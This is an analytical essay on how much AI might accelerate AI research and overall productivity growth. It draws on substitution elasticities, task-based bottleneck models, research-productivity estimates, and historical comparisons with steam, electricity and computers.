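The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. (Many papers write it as σ, but it is unrelated to software's share of progress.) Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and those below 1 are complements. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The Cobb–Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly 1.

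Below 1, extra labour can't fully make up for a shortage of computing power, and software progress has a ceiling. With equal weights on labour and experiments, the general formula is:

software multiplier = (½ × u^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to:

software multiplier = 2u / (u + 1)

An uplift of 3 now gives a multiplier of 1.5, and an uplift of 9 gives 1.8. However fast the researchers become, the multiplier stays below 2, so overall progress stays below 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

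The next table gives overall multipliers for different elasticities, still with σ at 0.5.

| Elasticity | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 3 | Uplift of 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.65 | 2.5 |
| 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 2.08 | none |

For uplifts of 2 or 3, the elasticity barely matters, so the conversion is more reliable for moderate speedups. For the same reason, a company with an uplift of 2 can learn very little from its own progress about how close the ceiling is.

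### Why estimates of the elasticity conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest the two inputs are good substitutes. On this test the elasticity was 2.58, high enough that computing power would set no ceiling on progress.

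Whitfill and Wu then changed the input from computing power to the number of experiments near the size of the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending from people towards experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

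So the same change in spending implies easy substitution if researchers need computing power in general, but almost no substitution if they need large experiments. The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year.

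This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate also has a problem, because allowing for the size of the newest models changed the answer enormously, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

A later estimate by Cunningham and colleagues casts doubt on the ratio. They estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, though the two estimates may define research compute differently. An error in the ratio could distort both results if its size changed over time, but not if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the newer paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

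Another approach is to borrow estimates from the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would cap software progress at about 6 times its old pace. The wider range of economic estimates gives caps from about 2 to 100 times the old pace.

Forethought argues that AI research is less constrained than this. Factory data mostly show the effect of adding workers, whereas AI could also make researchers think faster or better. As software gets more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments of a given quality. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so fewer near-frontier experiments could be run. If those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed down.

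That last argument is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. Forethought settles on roughly 0.83 to 1, partly because its author finds a software ceiling below 10 implausible after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour. That is an informed guess about a situation nobody has experienced. Forethought also objects that the economic data cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. This is a strong objection to forecasts of a thousandfold increase in labour, but a much weaker one for an uplift of 2 or 3.

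### Dividing research into tasks

A model with only two inputs leaves out the fact that AI can do only some parts of a researcher's job. Benjamin Jones instead treats research as a large collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and measures the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter, θ. When θ is −1, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks hold back the whole project.

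Jones keeps the research budget fixed but lets it move between tasks, so money saved on one task pays for more work on the others. Suppose a third of the budget is spent on machines and θ is −1. If every machine became infinitely productive, research would be only (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes or buildings, the limit would be 1.44 times.

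Taking over more human tasks makes a much bigger difference than getting better at the ones AI already does. With infinitely productive machines, the speedup is limited to 4 times when AI takes over a quarter of human tasks and 225 times when it takes over 90 per cent. A tenfold speedup is impossible until AI takes over about half, however good it is at the tasks it does. For AI companies, this suggests that broadening what AI can do will eventually matter more than making it better at coding. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar distinction in its model, where progress both gets more research out of each computer and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

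In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, and Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If this work now costs nothing and human work used to take half of the research budget, AI has removed 13 per cent of the cost. In Jones's model, with θ at −1, software progress then becomes 1/0.87², or 1.32, times as fast, but overall progress becomes only 1.16 times as fast.

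To get from there to an overall multiplier of 1.7, AI would have to make about 70 per cent of human research work free. The comparison is rough because Claude presumably also speeds up work that people lead, and the work it leads still needs some supervision.

Jones's case for a θ of about −1 rests mainly on a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a θ below zero in all of them, typically about −1. The study varied the people on research teams, not the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

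Jones also points to economics, his own field, where a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects far larger gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research lies somewhere between those fields and the laboratory sciences.

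Kwa uses the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code to estimate the elasticity between coding and other research work. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their output of code could at most have doubled. With an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to have made coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5 per cent of their time on it. Kwa considers this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Bottlenecks within researchers' own jobs are therefore probably no worse than in Jones's typical field, though this doesn't show how badly researchers need more computers.

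Another limit is how much the software can be improved. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity. AI may be excellent at improving such code, because a computer can check the result, but it can gain at most a factor of two. If AI speeds up only some kinds of improvement, progress may accelerate only until those run out, after which the slower kinds limit it.

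### Whether METR's result fits strong bottlenecks

The central estimate from METR's figures is an overall multiplier of 1.7, which is above the maximum of 1.5 that an elasticity of 0.5 allows. If both the estimate and the equal weights are right, the elasticity must be above 0.56. At an elasticity of 0.67, a multiplier of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 12, which is the uplift Anthropic's staff report. At 0.83, it requires about 7. Mowshowitz also lists among METR's conclusions that it observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be surprising if Anthropic were already close to a hard limit.

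But the strict version is still possible if the true multiplier is lower. The comparison with models from all developers gives a multiplier of about 1.3, and an uplift of 4 would explain that even at an elasticity of 0.5. The weights matter too. If labour counts for 70 per cent of research effort instead of half, the ceiling on overall progress rises to about 2.2, and an uplift of 6 would be enough to reach 1.7.

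The extra computing power for experiments that Tadepalli points to could also reconcile the two. If research compute grows in proportion to the labour uplift, u, software speeds up by u rather than u^0.55. Anthropic's pace of 1.9 implies that software is improving 2.8 times as fast, so an uplift of 2.8 would be enough. Kwa's estimate from the volume of code was also 2.8, although it was for the spring. AI alone, without the extra compute, would then have sped up software by 2.8^0.55, or 1.76 times, which accounts for 42 per cent of the increase in pace (0.76 of 1.8).

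Even with an elasticity of 0.5, software would improve about 2.8 times as fast if the uplift were 10 and experiment compute were 1.6 times its expected level. Kwa puts the growth of computing power at about threefold a year, so Anthropic's experiment compute would have had to grow nearly fivefold in one year. This remains possible, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how the company allocated its computing power at one point in time, which isn't enough to measure growth.

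An elasticity between about 0.6 and 1 fits the evidence best. The lower part of that range is right only if the very high uplifts that staff report are accurate or there was more experiment compute than usual. Values of 0.5 and below are possible mainly if METR's headline figure is too high or extra computers explain much of it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the range. The most reliable, but expensive, would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. But doubling is too small a change. With equal weights, twice the labour speeds up software by 1.33 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.41 times at an elasticity of 1, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. Ten times the labour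 would give a clearer difference, with speedups of 1.8 and 3.2 times.

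## Calculating the effect on economy-wide productivity growth

If AI doubled the productivity of all research in the economy, not only research at AI companies, economy-wide productivity would be about 8 per cent higher after ten years than without AI. The gain would keep growing for decades before levelling off at about 25 per cent.

The main rival growth models give similar ten-year gains, from 8 to 11 per cent, but their fifty-year gains range from 21 to 65 per cent. The assumption that AI doubles the speed of research is more doubtful than the calculation, because the evidence so far suggests that AI has sped up science as a whole by about 1.2 times.

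### How quickly research has become harder

Bloom and colleagues estimated American research effort by dividing spending on research, software and creative works by the earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year. TFP growth fell by almost half over the same period, so growth per unit of research effort fell 41-fold.

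At 4.3 per cent a year, research effort doubles about every 16 years. If AI doubled research effort, that would equal 16 years of past growth in effort. A multiplier of 1.5 would equal 9 years, and a multiplier of 3 would equal 26. US research effort has doubled more than four times since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth. But those doublings were gradual, and a sudden one would produce a visible jump.

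β is the rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the rate at which TFP grows. Research productivity has fallen by about 5 per cent a year and TFP has grown by about 1.5 per cent, so β is a little over 3. The 2017 version of the paper gives 3.4. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, credit Bloom and colleagues with a figure that implies 3.1. The choice hardly affects the next ten years. With 3.4 instead of 3.1, the ten-year gain from a doubling is 7.7 per cent instead of 7.9.

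### The path of productivity

Suppose that knowledge, A, has been growing at a rate g and that λ is 1. Multiplying both sides of the research production function by β · A^β gives:

yearly change in A^β = β · δ · S

So A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's research effort. Set A to 1 today. On the old path, A^β reaches e^(βgt) after t years, which is a rise of e^(βgt) − 1. If AI makes research m times as productive in every one of those years, the rise is m times as large. Dividing the new path by the old one gives:

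A^β relative to the old path = [1 + m(e^(βgt) − 1)] / e^(βgt)

The gain in A is this ratio raised to the power 1/β. With m = 2, β = 3.1, g = 1% and t = 10, e^(βgt) is 1.363, the numerator is 1 + 2 × 0.363 = 1.727, and the ratio is 1.267. Raising that to the power 1/3.1 gives 1.079, a gain of 7.9 per cent.

| m | Gain after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
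| 1.5 | 4.1% | 6.9% | 11% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| 3 | 15% | 24% | 36% | 43% |

The growth rate starts at m times its old value and then fades.

| m | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Larger speedups fade sooner because they use up the easier ideas faster. Half of the extra growth is gone after about 16 years when m is 1.5, 13 years when it is 2, and 9 years when it is 3.

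The eventual gain is easier to picture as a lead over the old path, measured in years. At 1 per cent growth, a 25 per cent gain is a lead of about 22 years. In general, the lead is ln(m) / (βg). For a doubling of research, this is also the time research productivity takes to fall by half. Bloom and colleagues calculated these half-lives for many areas, so their results also give the lead each area would eventually gain from a lasting doubling of research.

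| Area | β | Eventual lead from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 3.4 | 13 years |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 7 to 11 years |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 11 to 21 years |
| Listed companies, by sales | 1.1 | 6 years |

The economy's lead is 13 years here rather than 22 because productivity grew by more than 1 per cent a year in the past, which used up ideas faster. The 1 per cent in the calculation counts only the growth that Charles Jones attributes to ideas.

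Chips have a far lower β than corn, but doubling research would put both ahead by a similar number of years. Chips would eventually be 32 times as dense as on their old path, a level that an industry doubling density every two years would have reached ten years later. The same doubling of research would raise corn yields by only 10 to 17 per cent. The value of a speedup therefore depends heavily on which research it accelerates.

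The calculation also assumes that λ is 1, meaning no duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, the ten-year gain from a doubling falls from 7.9 to 5.9 per cent. The eventual gain stays at 25 per cent because the historical data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ implies a lower β.

The calculation also assumes that human research effort keeps growing by 3.1 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research inputs may already have contributed to the slowdown in productivity since about 2000. If human research effort stopped growing today, productivity growth would gradually decline, and a twofold speedup from AI would keep productivity at or above its old path for only about 40 years. In a country with a shrinking workforce, such a speedup may therefore keep growth from slowing rather than raise it.

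### When AI speeds up only part of research

Suppose AI doubles the productivity of one fifth of all research and does not affect the rest. Total research effort then rises to m = 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times its old level. Economy-wide productivity is 1.7 per cent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and eventually 6 per cent higher.

| Speedup in one fifth of research | Economy-wide m | Gain after 10 years | Eventually |
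|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 6% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.3% | 11% |

Adding the parts together like this treats an idea from one field as a full substitute for an idea from another, which cannot be right for very large speedups. A hundredfold speedup in a fifth of research would give an economy-wide multiplier of almost 21, even if drug companies still had to run every clinical trial at the old speed. If the fields need each other's results, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling the speed of a fifth of research gives an economy-wide multiplier of only 1.11 and a ten-year gain of 0.9 per cent, and no speedup in that fifth, however large, could raise the multiplier above 1.25.

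This calculation can also underestimate the effect. Some fields supply tools to all the others, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that this is why companies put so many researchers into chips even as each researcher achieved less. AI research is also such a field. If its output speeds up work in biology or engineering, that work should be added to the sped-up share, which then grows over time.

### A multiplier that keeps growing

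A constant multiplier raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Raising long-run growth requires a multiplier that rises every year, and the increase in productivity growth equals the multiplier's growth rate divided by β. Keeping productivity growth at 2 per cent a year instead of 1 would require the multiplier to grow by 3.1 per cent a year indefinitely, doubling every 22 years.

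The next table compares a multiplier that jumps to 2 and stays there with one that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years.

| Years | Rising multiplier | Gain from the rising multiplier | Gain from a constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 17% | 13% |
| 30 | 8 | 39% | 17% |

The case with the rising multiplier is behind for the first 17 years and then pulls ahead quickly. Both cases have the same multiplier after ten years, so an observer would need several measurements over time to tell which path the economy was on.

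A multiplier might keep rising because better technology makes AI better at research. Davidson and colleagues work out when this feedback becomes strong enough for growth to explode. Their model has four kinds of work that AI can take over: general research, ordinary production, AI software research and research on computer hardware. Growth eventually explodes if:

0.5 × f(general) + f(production) + f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) > 1

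Each f is the share of one kind of work that AI does. Automating all general research contributes only 0.5, because ideas in the wider economy get harder to find too quickly for the loop to sustain itself. Hardware has a weight of 5 because chips have a β of 0.2. Automating just over a fifth of hardware research would therefore be enough for the loop to sustain itself, as would automating about 14 per cent of each of the four kinds of work.

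That threshold is surprisingly low, for two reasons. First, it is the threshold for growth to explode eventually, and near it the acceleration could take a very long time. Second, the model combines human and AI work with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work.

Jones and Tonetti use a much lower elasticity and find that growth accelerates much more slowly. In their simulation, AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, and new ideas speed up further automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. On either path, a constant multiplier approximates the next ten years better than an explosion does. That would not hold if a feedback loop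 within AI research ran much faster than the one in the wider economy.

### Rival growth models

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu, who puts the ten-year gain in TFP at no more than 0.55 per cent, with Charles Jones, who has discussed growth of perhaps 10 per cent a year as a thought experiment. The two are largely answering different questions, since Acemoglu mostly counts the automation of ordinary work, whereas Jones imagines AI replacing people in innovation. In the model with β at 3.1, even briefly reaching 10 per cent productivity growth would require a tenfold multiplier, and half of the extra growth would be gone in three years.

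Growth models also differ on the effect of a given research speedup. The table shows the effect of a lasting doubling of research speed, again starting from 1 per cent growth.

| Model | Gain after 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, β = 3.1 | 7.9% | 21% | 25% |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 1.1 | 9.4% | 38% | 88% |
| Additive | 9.1% | 33% | 100% |
| Fully endogenous, β = 0 | 10.5% | 65% | no limit |

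#### Fully endogenous growth

Fully endogenous models, the older kind, set β to zero, which means research never gets harder. The 41-fold fall in US research productivity appears to refute this, but supporters reply that a growing economy produces more kinds of goods and researchers spread out across them. Each product might then keep the same number of researchers and improve at the same rate, even though the total number of researchers has risen greatly.

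Bloom and colleagues tested this reply on single products and companies, where it implies constant research productivity. They found that research productivity fell almost everywhere, by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields and roughly 10 per cent a year in listed companies. It fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies. But one measure for cotton rose, and research productivity in cancer increased between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling.

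Research that creates entirely new products might still be as productive as ever, if all of the growth in research effort has gone into improving existing ones. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out. If so, an AI speedup that mainly helped to create new kinds of products would be worth much more than the table's first row implies.

The company data support a milder version of the same view, with a β of about 1 rather than 3. That lower β would more than triple the eventual gain from a doubling. But sales growth is a poor measure of ideas, since a company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals.

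#### Additive growth

Economists also disagree about whether Bloom and colleagues chose an appropriate measure of research productivity, which the OECD describes as the central question. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant *percentage*, and they acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity grows by roughly constant *amounts*. On that view, a falling percentage growth rate is normal and does not mean that researchers are achieving less.

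If AI doubled the yearly increase in productivity from 1 point to 2, starting from a level of 100, productivity would reach 120 after ten years instead of 110, a gain of 9.1 per cent. Over the very long run, it would approach twice the level it would have reached without the doubling.

Research productivity has fallen even when growth is measured in absolute amounts instead of percentages. US productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so a given percentage increase is now about three times as large an amount, and the fall in research productivity is about 14-fold instead of 41-fold. If constant yearly gains have required ever more researchers, a single doubling of research from AI would not double those gains permanently, and the additive row in the table is too high after the first few decades.

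#### Models in which AI can slow innovation

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides innovation into two stages, in which AI first condenses existing knowledge and people then recombine the result into new ideas. Condensing knowledge keeps researchers from being overloaded, but condensing it too much leaves out connections they could have used. Faster AI progress can therefore make researchers less productive by filtering out knowledge that would have proved valuable later. The paper calls this an "AI trap", which occurs when an intermediate amount of knowledge reaches researchers.

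In this model, faster AI progress still raises long-run growth, even inside the trap, because enough extra people move into research to make up for their lower productivity. The result depends on AI improving at a constant percentage rate forever, with the rest of technology growing in proportion. That assumption is closer to a fully endogenous model than to a bounded speedup. The trap is more useful as a warning about measurement, since a company or country could see research output rise and miss that each researcher was contributing less.

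Mi and colleagues also cite evidence that research has not become less productive. Ando and co-authors found in 2025 that research in US manufacturing has become better at producing useful ideas, and that rivalry and obsolescence explain the slowdown in productivity. If that is right, competition would offset some of the gain from AI, because two competitors that both double their research speed may mostly make each other's products obsolete sooner.

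None of these models overturns the estimate for the first decade. For the longer run, a β of about 3 has the best support for the whole economy, but the company data and the loophole for new products both suggest that the eventual gain could be well above 25 per cent.

### How much AI is speeding up science

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest evidence so far. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). On average, they reported that AI saves them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

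Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, a labour uplift of about 1.2. If every researcher in the economy saved this much time and wasted none of it, productivity would be about 1.7 per cent higher after ten years, the same gain as from doubling a fifth of research.

Some of it probably goes to waste. Nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble, and the scientists also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory, so extra hypotheses pile up waiting to be tested. The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, and METR's trial with software developers gives reason to distrust such estimates.

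AI can also help individual scientists more than it helps science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, found that AI tools help individual scientists achieve more but narrow the range of topics studied across science. Codreanu and colleagues likewise found a shift towards safer questions. When more people work on the same questions, they duplicate more of each other's work, which lowers λ and reduces the gain in the first decades.

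In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's AI use. In the accompanying survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), that figure comes from 250 people imagining a discovery that would otherwise take ten years, so it does not show that discovery has sped up.

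Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which Benjamin Jones co-wrote, provides estimates by field. It combines data from about 207,000 research sessions with a survey of 528 scientists and an economic model that holds the research budget constant. Radar Digital's news report *Anthropic* (2026) gives the study's main results.

| Field | Research output with today's AI, widely adopted | If AI did all non-physical work |
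|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

The gap between the fields comes largely from physical work, which takes about 40 per cent of researchers' time in laboratory sciences. If a third of the economy's research gained as much as computing and the rest gained as much as chemistry, the economy-wide multiplier would be about 1.6. Productivity would then be about 5 per cent higher after ten years.

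That is best read as an optimistic estimate of what today's AI could do. The figures are modelled rather than observed, assume wide adoption, and leave out some equipment costs and the quality of the hypotheses. Hypothesis quality could matter a great deal. The scientists considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, but it made up only 4.2 per cent of sessions in Claude and 2.1 per cent in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Both this study and Google's focus on scientists, while much of the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measure is product development, software and films.

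Direct measurements of discoveries would be far more useful than surveys or models. However, MIT said in May 2025 that it had "no confidence" in the data behind one widely discussed attempt, a 2024 study of AI in materials science, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

For now, an economy-wide multiplier of about 1.2 is a reasonable estimate, and 1.6 is a plausible upper figure for today's AI. If either stayed constant, it would raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Codreanu and colleagues cite work by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson on how AI could raise growth for longer by letting scientists use more computing power.

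This matters because computing power can grow much faster than the number of researchers. Davidson and colleagues put capital's weight in research at about 0.1. Suppose AI raises that weight to 0.2, with all of the increase coming from computing, and computing power grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the number of researchers. Research effort would then grow 1 percentage point a year faster. With β at 3.1, productivity growth would eventually be about 0.3 points higher, for as long as computing power kept outgrowing the number of researchers by that much.

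## Comparing the result with steam, electricity and computers

Steam power added at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and it took 80 to 100 years after James Watt's engine to reach that peak. Electricity added between 0.5 and 1 point a year in the United States in the 1920s, and computers added about 1.8 points in the late 1990s. A lasting doubling of research speed would add roughly 0.6 points at its peak, near the bottom of the range for electricity.

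### US productivity growth since 1890

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) recalculates US TFP growth for 1899 to 1941 with methods that match the official post-war figures. The last two rows of the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The exceptional periods are in bold.

| Period | TFP growth per year |
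|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.9% |
| 1909–1919 | 0.6% |
| 1919–1929 | **1.6%** |
| 1929–1941 | **1.9%** |
| 1948–1960 | **2.0%** |
| 1960–1973 | **2.2%** |
| 1973–1989 | 0.5% |
| 1989–2000 | 1.0% |
| 2000–2007 | **1.4%** |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.1% |

For earlier years, Bakker and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon, who puts growth at only 0.46 per cent a year between 1890 and 1920.

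Researchers disagree about how the 1930s rank. Alexander Field called them the most technologically progressive decade of the century, but he relied on older data that didn't adjust enough for workers' rising education. Bakker and colleagues correct for this and find faster growth after the war. Field's ranking holds only with a large adjustment for the unemployment that remained in 1941.

The best and worst periods in the table are only 1.7 points apart, so a technology that adds half a point a year is very important. Even in the good decades, no single technology dominated. The industries behind Gordon's "great inventions", including electricity, the combustion engine and chemicals, supplied just under 40 per cent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. The three largest contributors were retail and wholesale trade, railways and farming.

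### What each technology added at its peak

Economists estimate a technology's contribution to growth by adding up the gains from the extra equipment that companies install, from the falling cost of making it, and, where they can measure them, from spillovers to the companies that use it.

| Technology | Counting from | Peak | Years to peak | Points a year at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 | 0.4 |
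| Electricity (US) | First commercial power stations, about 1880 | 1919–29 | About 40 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Computers (US) | First electronic computers, 1940s | 1996–2001 | About 50 | 1.8 |

(Counting from the microprocessor of 1971 instead, computers took about 25 years.)

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) puts the delay for steam at about 80 years, and the published version (Crafts 2004) puts it at about 100. The first figure runs to the start of the peak period and the second to its end. Watt's engine was a big improvement, but it still burned so much coal that water power stayed cheaper for many users. In 1830 steam supplied only as much power as water, and its contribution peaked after high-pressure engines had more than halved coal use again. Railways accounted for about two thirds of the peak contribution.

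Electricity spread slowly at first too. In 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* takes these figures from Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which used them to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

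Electricity's contribution to growth is uncertain because most of it may have come from spillovers. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) puts the total at 0.98 percentage points a year in the 1920s, including 0.7 points of spillovers from factories that reorganised around electric motors. Bakker and colleagues repeated the spillover estimate with more industries and got only 0.16 points. Their total for electricity, 0.23 points, leaves out investment in power stations and electrical equipment. Adding Crafts's figure for that investment, also 0.23 points, brings the total to about 0.5.

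Computers eventually added more than either steam or electricity. By the estimates of Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which Crafts combines into one series, computers, software and communications equipment were already adding 0.7 points a year between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did. Yet in 1987 Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The contribution from these technologies rose to 0.9 points in the early 1990s and 1.8 points in 1996–2001.

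Growth in output per hour then fell from 3.3 per cent a year between 1996 and 2004 to 1.5 per cent a year between 2005 and 2022, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). John Fernald, an economist at the same bank, found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that chips were still improving quickly and that information technology still contributed to growth after 2004, though less than before.

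The computer surge therefore appears to have raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Nine years of growth at 3.3 per cent instead of 1.5 left output per hour about 17 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Doubling research speed would take about 32 years to produce the same gain, and tripling it about 12, even if companies used every new idea immediately.

### Why the gains came late

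A new technology starts as a very small part of the economy. Between 1974 and 1990, the stock of computer hardware grew by almost 29 per cent a year, but it earned only 1 per cent of national income, so it added 0.29 percentage points a year to growth (28.8% × 0.01). Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

Companies also had to reorganise. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) describes how the first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey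 buildings. Many owners had to wait until it made sense to replace a working factory.

Work of this kind also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its operations around AI. Sales fall by 5 per cent while total hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, even though the five are building something valuable. Later they return to their old jobs, and the new methods make everyone 8 per cent more productive than before the redesign. Measured productivity then rises from 95 to 108 per cent of its original level, an increase of nearly 14 per cent, which overstates the improvement.

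Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. It occurs because national accounts record a new factory as an investment but, as Sytsma explains, record much of the spending on retraining and redesign as a running cost. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would put US TFP 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017.

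The J-curve alone is a poor argument for optimism, because a technology that never pays off would also produce weak productivity figures at first. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence that companies are investing in changes to how they work, such as records of retraining and redesign.

Current US data are ambiguous. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had entered a period of high growth by the end of 2025. The estimate was 57 per cent based on output per hour and 21 per cent based on TFP. The model's results were also mixed when it used data only up to 1997, although the computer surge had already begun by then. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate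 generative AI.

### How much diffusion delays the benefit

Suppose an invention needs 10 years of research and then 25 years to spread through the economy. Doubling research speed cuts the research to 5 years, so people get the full benefit after 30 years instead of 35, a reduction of only one seventh. Tripling it cuts the total to a little over 28 years, and even instant research would leave the 25 years needed for the invention to spread.

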